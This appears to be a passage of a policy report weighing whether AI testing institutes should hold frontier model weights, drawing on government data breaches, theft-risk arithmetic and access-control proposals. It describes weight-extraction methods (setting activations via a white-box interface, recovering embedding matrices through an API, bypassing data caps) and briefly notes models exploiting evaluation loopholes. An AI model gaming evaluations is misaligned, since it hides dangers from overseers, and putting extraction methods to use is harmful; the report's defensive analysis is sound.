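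The OPM breach also weakens government vetting, one advantage a government institute has over a developer. Background files record people's debts, health problems and foreign contacts, which could help a foreign service choose whom to bribe or blackmail. An institute that relies on government vetting therefore depends on another agency to protect the files on its staff.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is a closer match for a verifier, because companies give it confidential data to assess medicines before they go on sale. In December 2020 the agency disclosed that hackers had broken in. Pfizer and BioNTech said the hackers had accessed documents submitted for approval of their COVID-19 vaccine, which were stored on the agency's server (Paganini, *European Medicines Agency targeted by cyber attack*). The agency's *Cyberattack on EMA* says the breach was limited to one computer application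 and the hackers mainly targeted data about COVID-19 medicines and vaccines.

The European Medicines Agency later found some of the companies' documents on the internet. The hackers had also "manipulated" them, according to The Independent's *EU regulator*. The stolen emails and documents dated from November, so the agency seems to have noticed within weeks of the theft, though the intruders could have entered earlier. The agency called the police, notified the companies and went on assessing vaccines. Pfizer and BioNTech had to submit their data to sell the vaccine in the EU, and they could do little to protect the copies they sent.

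A breach at CISA, the US agency that helps defend civilian networks, is a more encouraging case. In January 2024 an intruder broke into its Chemical Security Assessment Tool, through which chemical plants had submitted accounts of their weaknesses and plans to address them. The intruder exploited a flaw in a remote-access device, installed a program to control the device, and used the program several times over two days. CISA noticed on 26 January, three days after the intrusion began, and took the system offline. It found no evidence that anyone had copied the data, which was encrypted, but it warned the companies in June because it could not rule out unauthorised access. CISA still held the data even though the law that let it collect this information had lapsed in July 2023, about six months before the breach.

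The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, took much longer to notice an intruder. In February 2025 it discovered that someone was using an administrator's account to read staff email. The intruder had reportedly been doing so since mid-2023 and had access to about 150,000 messages. In April the OCC told Congress that some of the emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Its acting head blamed long-standing weaknesses in the organisation and promised to hold people accountable.

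JPMorgan Chase and BNY reportedly responded by limiting what they sent the OCC electronically, even though the law requires them to submit to supervision. Developers share models with CAISI and AISI voluntarily, so after a breach they could cut back further than the banks did.

*Dutch Police Arrest ‘Reformed’ Hacker in Shiny Hunters Investigation* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the criminal group ShinyHunters stole highly sensitive data from the FBI in September 2026, in the days after Dutch police arrested a man suspected of helping the group. The FBI handles criminal investigations and counter-intelligence, so it has more experience with spies and hackers than most agencies. An extortion group would normally rank below state attackers on RAND's scale, so the theft is a worse sign for the FBI's defences than a loss to a foreign intelligence service would be.

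### International bodies

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and holds confidential information about its member states' nuclear programmes. In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo published the contact details of more than 100 experts who had worked with the agency. The IAEA said the details came from an old server it had already shut down, and that it did not believe the group had obtained confidential inspection data. It is unclear how long the group had held the details. The agency investigated possible weaknesses in its systems. The incident is poor evidence of how well it protects inspection records.

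In April 2018, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, tried to break into the wireless network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They parked a hired car beside its headquarters in The Hague, with their hacking equipment in the boot. At the time, the OPCW was analysing the nerve agent used to poison a former Russian spy in England. Dutch intelligence officers stopped the GRU team before it got into the network, and the Netherlands expelled the four men. A treaty agency has no intelligence service of its own, so it may learn of an attack like this only if its host country detects it and chooses to help.

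In July 2019, hackers broke into dozens of servers at UN offices in Geneva and Vienna through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software for which a fix was available. They reportedly took about 400 gigabytes of data. UN technicians were warning colleagues by the end of August, about six weeks later, but the organisation did not tell most of its staff. The news agency The New Humanitarian revealed the breach in January 2020. Because the UN has legal immunity, no national data protection authority could force it to explain what it had lost. A treaty agency with similar immunity could conceal a breach from the developers whose models it held.

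The International Criminal Court (ICC) detected an intrusion in September 2023 and described it the following month as a targeted attack for espionage. It did not name a culprit or say publicly what the intruders had taken. The court worked with the Dutch authorities and brought forward security improvements. In June 2025 it announced another sophisticated, targeted attack, which it said it had detected and contained. Dutch intelligence also stopped a GRU officer in 2022 who had posed as a Brazilian student to get an internship at the court.

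### Insiders and outside attackers

The table leaves out the IAEA and the second attack on the ICC because too little is public about how long the intruders had access. It also leaves out the OPCW because the attempt against it failed.

| Case | Who took or accessed the material | Time before the body noticed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, Snowden | Contractor | About 11 months | Unexplained absence and publication |
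| CIA, Vault 7 | Employee | About a year | Publication |
| NSA, Martin | Contractor | Up to 20 years | Reportedly a tip from Kaspersky |
| Air National Guard, Teixeira | Junior airman | More than a year | Files spread online |
| NSA, Shadow Brokers | Unknown | Unknown | Publication, unless the NSA knew earlier |
| OPM | Outside hackers | About 20 months for the first intruder | Warning from outside |
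| EMA | Outside hackers | Probably weeks | Not public |
| CISA's chemical tool | Outside hacker | Three days | CISA's own monitoring |
| OCC | Outside hacker | Reportedly about 20 months | Unusual activity by an administrator's account |
| UN | Outside hackers | About six weeks | UN staff; publication followed later |
| ICC (2023) | Outside hackers | Unknown | The court's own monitoring |

At the intelligence agencies, every case with a known culprit began with an insider. None of these insiders held a senior post, and most were computer administrators, technicians or programmers. Letting only a few system administrators handle the weights would not be enough for a testing institute, because Snowden was a system administrator. This restriction would exclude researchers who only need to query a model, but not the people with the best means of copying it. The institute would still need two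 people present whenever anyone moves the weights, and would need to monitor its administrators as closely as everyone else.

Isolated networks probably explain part of the difference. An outsider can attack a regulator's email from another country but has to find a way into a classified facility, while an employee already inside can carry out a drive. If an institute moved its copy of the weights to a classified network, outside hackers would find them harder to steal, and insiders would account for more of the remaining risk. The institute would then need strict controls on removable drives as well as the limits on outgoing data in RAND's top security levels, because limiting network traffic doesn't prevent someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

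The pattern may also reflect which cases become public. Courts try insiders, and leakers often publish what they take, whereas a foreign service that hacks an intelligence agency wants to keep the operation secret, and its victim usually does too. Some cases are also hard to classify as insider or outsider theft. Pho took files home and outsiders allegedly stole them from his computer, and an outsider used a contractor's login to enter OPM.

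Hiring for technical skill can also make insiders harder to judge. The man whom Dutch police arrested in the ShinyHunters investigation had worked as a software engineer at a security company and volunteered for a non-profit that finds software flaws, while extorting companies under another name. A court convicted him for that conduct in 2023, but he has not been convicted in the new case. A testing institute recruits people with the same skills to run simulated attacks, and checking his technical reputation and public-interest volunteering would not have exposed him.

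### What the cases show about model weights

Lists of breaches cannot show how often governments fail to keep secrets, because agencies do not announce the ones they have kept. The lists also omit thefts that nobody detected. The CIA task force admitted that if a state had taken the Vault 7 material and published nothing, the agency might still have been unaware of the loss, and that the same was true of most data on its specialised systems. The known cases therefore give a minimum number of losses, but not a rate that could be used to estimate the chance that a verifier would lose a model.

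The British government kept secret until 1974 that its codebreakers had read German messages during the Second World War, though thousands of people had worked on the project. Germany did not find out in time to protect its ciphers. But John Cairncross, who worked at the codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, had been passing decoded messages to the Soviet Union, then a British ally. A verifier with no publicly known leaks could also be losing secrets to a foreign intelligence service without knowing it.

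Weights do not need to stay secret for decades, because open-weight models soon catch up. British government mathematicians worked out public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept it secret until 1997, but academics had also invented it by 1977, so for most of that time the method was already public. Similarly, a verifier could lose an old model without giving the thief much advantage. The danger is greatest in the months before and after release. In several of the cases above, an intruder or insider went unnoticed for longer than that, so a thief might get most of the benefit before a verifier noticed the theft.

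Size gives weights some protection that emails and reports lack, but only for the largest models, and only if the institute controls drives and network traffic. The CIA task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder containing the finished versions of all the agency's tools, partly because its size, several terabytes, made it harder to export. The folder was also better protected than the rest, so size may not have been decisive. A 2.4-terabyte model would be about as large as that folder, but a 240-gigabyte model would be smaller than the UN's reported loss, and a 60-gigabyte one would be a third of the CIA's lowest estimate of its loss.

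A thief also needs nearly all of a model's weights to run it, whereas someone who steals a tenth of an email archive can read those emails. An institute could therefore benefit from stopping a theft partway, which would have helped OPM or the OCC much less. It could also let most of its staff use a model without opening the file. Intelligence reports are harder to restrict because people have to read them to use them, and Teixeira's leak exploited a system designed to give many people access.

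The comparison with documents is too optimistic in two respects. Governments can change codes or move agents after a leak, but a developer cannot make a stolen model stop working. An attacker can also use a stolen model for new tasks. The hacking tools are a better comparison on this second point, since other states used them as soon as they had them. But even those tools lost value as organisations installed Microsoft's fix for the Windows flaw that the NSA's tool exploited.

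Vault 7 is the closest comparison to an insider stealing weights. An employee took a large amount of data, including source code for hacking tools, from a technical unit under pressure to work quickly. The data sat on a specialised network that had passed the agency's certification. However, WikiLeaks probably never had the finished tools, whereas a stolen copy of the weights would be the finished model. The Shadow Brokers' release better shows what could happen after a theft, when stolen capabilities reach other states and criminals. Snowden's case shows how an administrator can exploit legitimate access, but he took so many documents that it makes stealing a single well-guarded file look easier than it is. The IAEA's loss of a contact list has almost no bearing on weight theft, and OPM's neglected systems are a poor comparison for a small facility built for one purpose.

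These cases include only public bodies, so they do not show whether a developer would have done better. Private companies have also lost government secrets. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China obtained one of the company's signing keys and used it to read US officials' email. AI developers have disclosed too little about their own record of keeping secrets for anyone to judge whether a verifier would protect them less well.

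EMA and the OCC most resemble verifiers that test models remotely, as AISI and CAISI mostly appear to do. Such an institute holds no weights, but its email and file servers may contain reports on how to defeat a developer's safeguards, details of unreleased models, and logins to those models. These files are as small and easy to copy as the ones hackers took from the regulators. If the institute noticed the theft and promptly told the developer, the developer could cancel the logins and repair the safeguards.

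## Does sharing weights with a verifier add to the risk of theft or only move it?

Sharing weights with a verifier adds to the risk of theft when the developer keeps its own copy, because a thief then has two places to try instead of one. Sharing lowers the risk only if it leads the developer to guard its own copy better, or if it is confidential and replaces something riskier, such as publishing the weights. How much risk it adds depends on how often each holder would lose a model, which cannot be calculated from the record of public bodies. A worked example therefore has to assume these probabilities, so it can illustrate how the risks combine but cannot estimate them for a real developer or institute.

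### One more copy

Suppose five developers each have one valuable model and a 5% chance each year of having it stolen. A verifier keeps copies of all five models in one place and also faces a 5% yearly chance of theft, in which the thief takes all of them. Assume for now that the six risks are independent. In the table, n is the number of developers, p is each developer's yearly chance of a theft, and q is the verifier's.

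| Outcome in one year | No verifier | Verifier holds all five models |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model stolen | 1 − (1 − p)^n = 22.6% | 1 − (1 − p)^n × (1 − q) = 26.5% |
| Average number of models stolen | n × p = 0.25 | n × (p + q − pq) = 0.49 |
| All five models stolen | p^n = about 3 in 10 million | q + (1 − q) × p^n = about 5% |

The chance that a thief gets at least one model rises modestly, because the verifier adds a sixth place to break into. The average number of models stolen almost doubles, because each model is now in two places. The chance of losing every model rises most, because a single break-in at the verifier is enough, while thieves would otherwise have to succeed against all five developers in the same year.

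A much more secure verifier would still have this weakness. If q were 1%, the average number of stolen models would be 0.30, close to the figure without a verifier, but the chance of losing all five would be about 1%. The verifier could keep each model on a separate system with separate staff, much as the CIA's task force recommended for the agency's most dangerous hacking tools. If each system had its own 5% chance of theft, the chance of losing all five would fall to about 9 in a million, but the chance of losing at least one would rise to 40.1%. Separation is therefore worthwhile only if losing five models would be far worse than losing one.

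For a single developer, sharing raises the chance of having its model stolen from 5% to 9.75%. The increase is largest for the best-guarded companies. Sharing would raise a 1% risk to almost 6%, but a 20% risk only to 24%.

### When sharing would lower the risk

Sharing could lower a model's total risk if the verifier helped the developer improve its own security. Call the developer's new chance of a theft p′. The model stays safe only if neither copy is stolen, which has a probability of (1 − p′) × (1 − q). Without sharing, the probability was 1 − p. Sharing therefore helps only if (1 − p′) × (1 − q) is greater than 1 − p, which rearranges to:

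p′ < (p − q) / (1 − q)

If the developer's risk of theft before sharing (p) is 5% and the verifier's risk (q) is 1%, the developer must cut its own risk by about a fifth, to below 4.04%, for the total risk to fall. If q is 4%, the developer must cut its risk by about four-fifths, to below 1.04%. If the verifier is no safer than the developer was before sharing, no improvement by the developer can lower the total risk.

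A cut of a fifth seems achievable, since government security experts know about attacks that companies don't. But those experts could inspect a developer's security without taking a copy of its model, which would bring the same improvement without the extra risk. Their knowledge is therefore a better argument for security inspections than for custody.

Limiting how long the verifier holds the weights reduces the risk more reliably. If the verifier's yearly risk of theft is 5%, spread evenly over the year, its risk over 30 days is 1 − 0.95^(30/365), or about 0.4%. If a developer with the same yearly risk lent its model for 30 days, the total risk would rise from 5% to about 5.4%. To keep the total at 5%, the developer would have to cut its own risk to about 4.6%.

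That figure assumes that the verifier deletes its copy and that a thief has to break in again each time. One intruder at the US Office of Personnel Management went unnoticed for about 20 months. An intruder who stayed that long at a verifier could copy each model as it passed through, even if the verifier never held more than one at a time.

### Larger hoards, shared flaws and selective thieves

A verifier's risk probably grows with the number of models it holds. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers reserve their most expensive operations for a handful of targets, and a building with five frontier models is a more likely choice than a building with one. If holding more models doubled the verifier's risk, q, to 10%, the chance of at least one theft would be 30.4% and the average number of stolen models about 0.7. Attackers might shift their effort from the developers to the verifier,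 which would make the developers' own copies safer. But they would switch only if the verifier looked like the better opportunity, so developers should not expect to gain overall.

The five developers and the verifier would share some weaknesses, because they buy the same chips and use much of the same software. Suppose that each still has a 5% yearly risk of theft, but that this includes a 1% chance of a shared flaw that exposes all six at once. The chance of losing all five models is then about 1% without a verifier and 5% with one. The verifier makes that loss five times as likely, compared with 160,000 times if the risks are independent. The figure of 3 in 10 million for losing all five without a verifier assumes independence, which is probably false. Shared flaws also mean that the verifier's copies add slightly less to average losses, because the flaw that exposes the verifier would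 sometimes have exposed the developers anyway. Average losses rise to 0.44 models instead of 0.49.

Some thieves want only the best model. The other four copies are worth little to them, and the verifier raises their chance of stealing the best one from 5% to 9.75%. The verifier's test results would also save them the work of finding out which model is best.

### The LLaMA leak

In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA models with vetted outsiders and soon lost control of them. It announced the models on 24 February, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company wanted to help researchers who lacked large computing infrastructure. Applicants could come from universities, governments, civil society or industry laboratories, and Meta approved them case by case. The licence allowed only noncommercial research, partly to prevent misuse.

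About a week later, someone posted a torrent link on the anonymous message board 4chan. Torrents distribute files among many users' computers, so there is no central server to shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that copies spread quickly and that someone proposed adding the link to Meta's own GitHub page. At two bytes per weight, the largest model would have taken up 130 gigabytes and the smallest 14.

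Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes this as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It had at least one copy removed from GitHub on copyright grounds, but the torrents remained. Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position of all, because the model was still relatively closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out".

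In June 2023 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive about the leak of its LLaMA model. They argued that wide distribution, even if unauthorised, had been a realistic possibility from the start (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They also criticised Meta for letting researchers download the model instead of "centralizing and restricting access" (VentureBeat, *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*). Two years later they introduced the bill that would let the Energy Department demand weights from developers. Sharing weights with one department is more centralised than sharing them with a list of approved researchers, but it would still add a holder.

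Next TV's *Meta Artificial Intelligence Leak Draws Bipartisan Hill Concern* reports that the senators asked how many people had received the model. The number matters because each recipient held a copy on machines that Meta did not control. AISI had 22 partner organisations in early 2024. Nothing suggests that they received weights, but if a verifier gave copies to 22 outside experts and each had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 20%.

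The leak is weaker evidence about a single, well-guarded institute. Meta's recipients had no duty to keep the model in a secure room, and a licence can't stop someone willing to break it anonymously. The stakes were also lower, because in July 2023, a few months after the leak, Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence.

### How long stolen weights keep their value

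A stolen model loses most of its value once anyone can download an equally good one. Researchers usually estimate how long this takes by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between their release dates.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. CAISI (2026) assessed the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro with a statistical method borrowed from exam scoring, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the same method to a newer one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes the most recent estimate, which is for the cyber skills of GLM-5.3.

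| Source | Abilities covered | Estimated lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General (GLM-5.2) | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber (GLM-5.2) | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |

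A reasonable estimate is that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. The gap in general ability may be nearer the high end of that range, because open models tend to do better on public tests than on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that some private tests may exaggerate the gap, because researchers run open models through outside hosting companies that can degrade their performance.

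The lag was longer two years ago. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. AISI's own estimate of the cyber lag has also fallen from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

A thief who took a model a month before its release would therefore have something the public could not match for about five to nine months. A 30-day loan before release exposes the model when a stolen copy is worth most. Suppose the copy keeps its full value until release and then loses it steadily over eight months. A verifier that held the model for all nine months would bear the same risk as five months at full value. The 30-day loan would be much safer, but it would carry a fifth of that risk in only a ninth of the time.

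The lag could be longer for the most dangerous models. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in models' cyber ability in April 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. It cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will make the same jumps. British and American testers later found Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, well behind the leading US models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, NIST reports. In CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 had scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%.

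The capabilities of open models also limit the harm that a theft adds. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. A criminal who wants to do that does not need to steal a model from a verifier, but a state might still have a reason to try if it wants capabilities that Mythos Preview had and GLM-5.3 lacks.

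### No sharing, custody or public release

Whether confidential custody increases proliferation depends on what the developer would otherwise do with the model. The table gives the chance that people the developer did not choose will have the weights within a year, assuming p and q are both 5% and custody lasts all year.

| Policy | Model the developer would otherwise publish | Model the developer would otherwise keep closed |
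|---|---|---|
| No sharing | Falls from certainty to 5% | Stays at 5% |
| Confidential custody | Falls from certainty to 9.75% | Rises from 5% to 9.75% |
| Public release | Stays certain | Rises from 5% to certainty |

Supporters who say custody is much safer than release and critics who say it nearly doubles the risk of theft are therefore both right, but about different models.

If a developer plans to publish a model anyway, lending it to a verifier first has little downside. A theft during the loan would give the thief the model a few weeks early. The verifier might also find a danger serious enough to change the developer's mind about publishing. Özcan and colleagues favour this order and propose a tiered system in which developers release weights only with credible evidence that they can effectively reduce the risks.

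The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If the agencies take copies of the weights they review, they will add to the risk of theft for models that would have stayed closed, without checking the models whose weights are about to become public. Reviewing models through remote access would avoid most of that added risk.

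The table counts every outsider who gets the weights as a harm, so it leaves out the benefits of public release. AISI lists several, including use without sending data to the developer and safety research that needs the model's internals. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release whom The Next Web also quotes, thinks this is overstated because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own. A state that stole a closed model would keep the benefits for itself, so theft can be worse than release for everyone else.

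*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting access may move risk instead of reducing it, because people who cannot get a model openly turn to smuggled hardware, foreign providers or unmonitored systems. It cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people get around restrictions, but they concern chips and commercial chatbots and provide little evidence about whether withholding a particular set of weights would fail.

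The lag strengthens his argument. If a comparable open model usually appears within four to eight months, a developer that chooses custody over release only delays proliferation by about that long. The delay is still useful. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

### Use by the state that holds the model

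A developer could lose control of its model without a theft, because a government that receives weights for testing could also use them for espionage, cyberattacks or surveillance. The theft calculations don't include this risk. If a developer considered such use as bad as theft and also gave it a 5% chance, the chance of losing control of its model in a year of custody would be 14.3%.

There is no well-documented public case of a state using a model in this way after receiving it only for testing. The concern rests on incentives, which are strongest where an intelligence agency has a leading role in testing, as the NSA does under Executive Order 14409. The NSA faced a similar conflict when it built a hacking tool around a Windows flaw it could have reported to Microsoft. A capable model could find many such flaws during testing, and the testers would have to decide whether to report them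 or keep them secret.

The order calls for protections on use, so the White House's unpublished framework may set limits. The Federation of American Scientists has also criticised the choice of "trusted partners" for early access, because no public criteria exist. It proposes that NIST, consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what each partner does. Public criteria would help outsiders notice if a partner's real purpose was to use a model's offensive abilities.

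The concern is weaker when a government can get the same model openly, as the NSA did with Mythos. A test copy would add to that government's power mainly if it had fewer safeguards than the version the developer offers, or if the developer had refused to allow a particular use. It would add more to the power of a government that the developer would not accept as a customer.

Custody also makes misuse harder to detect. A developer that hosts the model can record how much the government uses it and cut off access, although officials would object to a company reading classified questions. Once the government has a copy, only its own auditors can check how it is used. Running a model on a large scale takes a lot of hardware, which a small testing institute lacks. The US government could probably find it, since the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's capacity in large clusters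 of AI chips, according to data Gomes cites.

### What testing can prevent

The added risk might be worth taking if the tests prevented something worse. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Companies run many such tests themselves, so outside verifiers deserve only part of the credit. AISI and CAISI have also found flaws that developers then fixed, including the two in ChatGPT Agent.

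Lending a model's weights to a verifier for 30 days adds about 0.4 percentage points to the risk of theft. If a theft and an undetected danger would do equal harm, the loan is worthwhile when testing prevents serious harm from more than one model in 250. If the verifier keeps the weights for a full year, the threshold is about one in 21. If a theft would do ten times as much harm, the thresholds rise to one in 25 for the 30-day loan and almost one in two for the full year. Nobody knows how often testing prevents serious harm, but these rough figures suggest that brief custody is much easier to justify than a permanent collection.

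Models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a verifier could take on the risk of holding a model and still miss what is dangerous about it.

Hurel and colleagues, whose study Google supported, describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access for fear of leaks, leaving evaluators without the information they need for their tests. Giving a verifier custody of the weights could end the stalemate if the verifier was secure enough for developers to trust. A theft from the verifier would probably make every developer more restrictive, including those whose weights were not stolen.

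The comparison should count only the harm that testers need a copy of the weights to prevent. For its July 2026 assessment, CAISI ran the Chinese open models on its own cloud-based servers but queried OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. The developers' external safeguards were switched off for the ability tests, though the models kept their trained refusals. CAISI could therefore measure Mythos Preview's hacking skills without creating another copy of its weights that could be stolen.

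## Can testers examine a model without holding a copy?

Testers can do most of their work, including much of the white-box testing, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. This makes them more dependent on the developer, which could show them the wrong model or watch how they test it. Confidential computing could reduce that dependence by encrypting the model in memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it, but it protects poorly against someone who can open the machine.

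### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

In May 2026 Hurel and colleagues published an Access–Risk Matrix, which rates the risks of different kinds of access to closed models. They developed it in three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and people from frontier developers. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project.

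A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access. A medium rating means the access helps a thief but isn't the main route, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. The ratings for model theft are as follows.

| What the evaluator can do | Risk of model theft | Main route to theft |
|---|---|---|
| Send queries and read outputs | Medium | Training an imitation on the answers |
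| Read the model's internals | High | Copying the weights |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | Copying the weights with safeguards removed |
| Use the computing infrastructure | Medium | Side-channel attacks, which infer data from signals such as a machine's timing or power use |

Hurel and colleagues call these ratings indicative, and some need care when applied to a verifier. Queries get a medium rating because they count imitation as theft. The high rating for reading internals covers everything from a few activations to every weight in the model, but only reading every weight amounts to custody. The medium rating for infrastructure looks low for someone who can reach the machines that run the model. However, Hurel and colleagues also rate infrastructure access as a high risk for stolen credentials and for access that continues after a test ends, and they describe it as the hardest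 kind to detect and revoke.

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, because an attacker could plant a backdoor or remove safeguards. A developer can limit that danger by letting testers alter only a separate copy on its own servers and deleting the copy afterwards.

Their controls against theft include secure enclaves, environments that block exports, logs of each session, staff screening and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data. They suggest hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically and searches for dormant accounts to protect against stolen or forgotten logins. They also suggest that evaluators pass a security assessment before receiving access. They make the developer responsible for all the technical controls, which makes sense while the developer runs the model. A verifier with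 custody of the model would have to take over many of those controls.

Like the rest of the study, the matrix leaves out government regulators, and its controls are designed for two sides that have a contract or a memorandum of understanding. CAISI and AISI test models under voluntary agreements, so most of the controls could apply to them. The controls fit the EU's AI Office less well, because a company might struggle to impose staff screening or a security assessment on its own regulator.

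### Five arrangements

The table compares five ways to give a verifier some use of a model without a readable copy of its weights.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Tests it allows | What can still leak | Whom the tester must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote white-box interface | Developer | Questions, fine-tuning, and work on activations within set limits | Details of the architecture, possibly some weights | Developer |
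| Testing at the developer's site | Developer | Nearly all, including tests with new tools | Whatever testers see and remember | Developer, though testers can check more for themselves |
| Confidential computing | The machine's host, in encrypted form | Those that the approved software supports | Approved outputs; all the weights if the hardware fails | Chip maker and anyone who can open the machine |
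| Sealed hardware | Verifier, in a unit it cannot open | Those built into the unit | Approved outputs; all the weights if someone defeats the seal | Maker of the unit and the developer that loaded it |
| Split keys | Verifier, as an encrypted file | None until enough key holders cooperate | Nothing useful from one part of the key | The other key holders |

### Remote white-box interfaces

A remote white-box interface works like an ordinary API with more commands. A tester could ask for the activations at one layer while the model reads a prompt, alter them to see how the answer changes, or submit examples for fine-tuning. The developer's server runs each request and sends back the result.

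Charnock and colleagues explain that testers get more accurate estimates from output probabilities than from repeated sampling. For example, if a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a black-box tester would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A tester who can read the probability of each word can multiply those probabilities to calculate the chance of that answer directly. With deeper access, testers can also look for internal patterns associated with lying, or fine-tune the model towards a goal of their own to see what abilities emerge.

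The same probabilities reveal something about the model's design. A model might score 100,000 word fragments each time it chooses the next one, but calculate those scores from only 10,000 internal numbers. Someone who collects enough full sets of scores can work out how many internal numbers there are and reconstruct much of the layer that turns them into scores. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that researchers have extracted embedding matrices, which link word fragments to internal numbers, from OpenAI models through typical API access. In the example above, the matrix would contain 1 billion weights, or 0.2% of a model with 500 billion.

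An interface is riskier if it lets testers set activations as well as read them. Much of a model consists of layers that multiply a list of inputs by a grid of weights. If a tester could set one input to 1 and the rest to 0, the outputs would be one column of that grid. Repeating this for every input would reveal the whole layer. A developer can make this harder by rounding the results, adding noise, limiting which activations a tester can set, or watching for repetitive requests. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts in RAND's 2024 study disagreed widely about how plausible it was to infer weights from a model's answers. Those experts were considering ordinary queries, so an interface with more commands calls for more caution.

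A remote tester cannot tell which model is answering or whether the developer has altered the readings. The developer can also see the tester's questions and fine-tuning data. That may not matter in a cooperative test, but it does if the questions are classified or the tester suspects the developer of cheating.

These interfaces also take time to build and learn. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may lack staff experienced enough to set up the necessary safeguards. They report that AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A tester with so little time would probably have to rely on familiar methods, even if the developer offered better tools.

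### Limiting the data that leaves

A cap on outgoing data protects against both direct copying and reconstruction through an interface, because a thief who wants the complete weights must extract roughly as much information as they contain. If a developer allows 1 gigabyte a day to leave the system where testers work, copying a 1-terabyte file, which can hold 500 billion weights at two bytes each, would take about 1,000 days. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by about four to eight months, so the stolen model would have lost most of its value by then.

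A thief could copy the file faster by compressing it. At half a byte per weight, the same model would take up 250 gigabytes and take 250 days to copy, though it would probably lose some quality. Compression would save little time if the 1-terabyte file already used the smaller format. The cap also has to cover the whole system. If 20 testers each had their own 1-gigabyte daily allowance, someone who controlled all their accounts could copy the full file in 50 days.

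Someone with physical access to the machines could bypass the cap by copying the whole file to a portable drive, which would take about 17 minutes at 1 gigabyte a second. A developer would therefore also need to lock the machines, disable their ports and search people as they leave, and these controls would have to cover administrators as well as testers.

The cap would barely affect black-box testing, because a gigabyte holds about 200 million word fragments. For the same reason, it would not stop someone from collecting enough answers to train an imitation of the model. It would restrict white-box testing much more, because a gigabyte might hold a 100-layer model's activations for only 500 word fragments, or about a page of text.

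A developer couldn't use such a low cap on servers that answer millions of customers. It would need separate machines for testing, and the weights on its public servers would still need other protection.

### Testing at the developer's site

Testers who work in the developer's building can use new tools and examine a model's internals without sending large amounts of data over a network. They can also interview staff and read internal records. METR did some of this during its six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI's four private evaluators are due to work on site too.

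In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors use company devices that record the auditors' activity, or work on the company's premises under controlled conditions. They compare this to the "clean rooms" that companies use before a merger, where a small team examines confidential files but takes no part in decisions that could create a conflict of interest. Charnock and colleagues add escorts, document-reading rooms and a ban on wireless connections from visitors' own devices.

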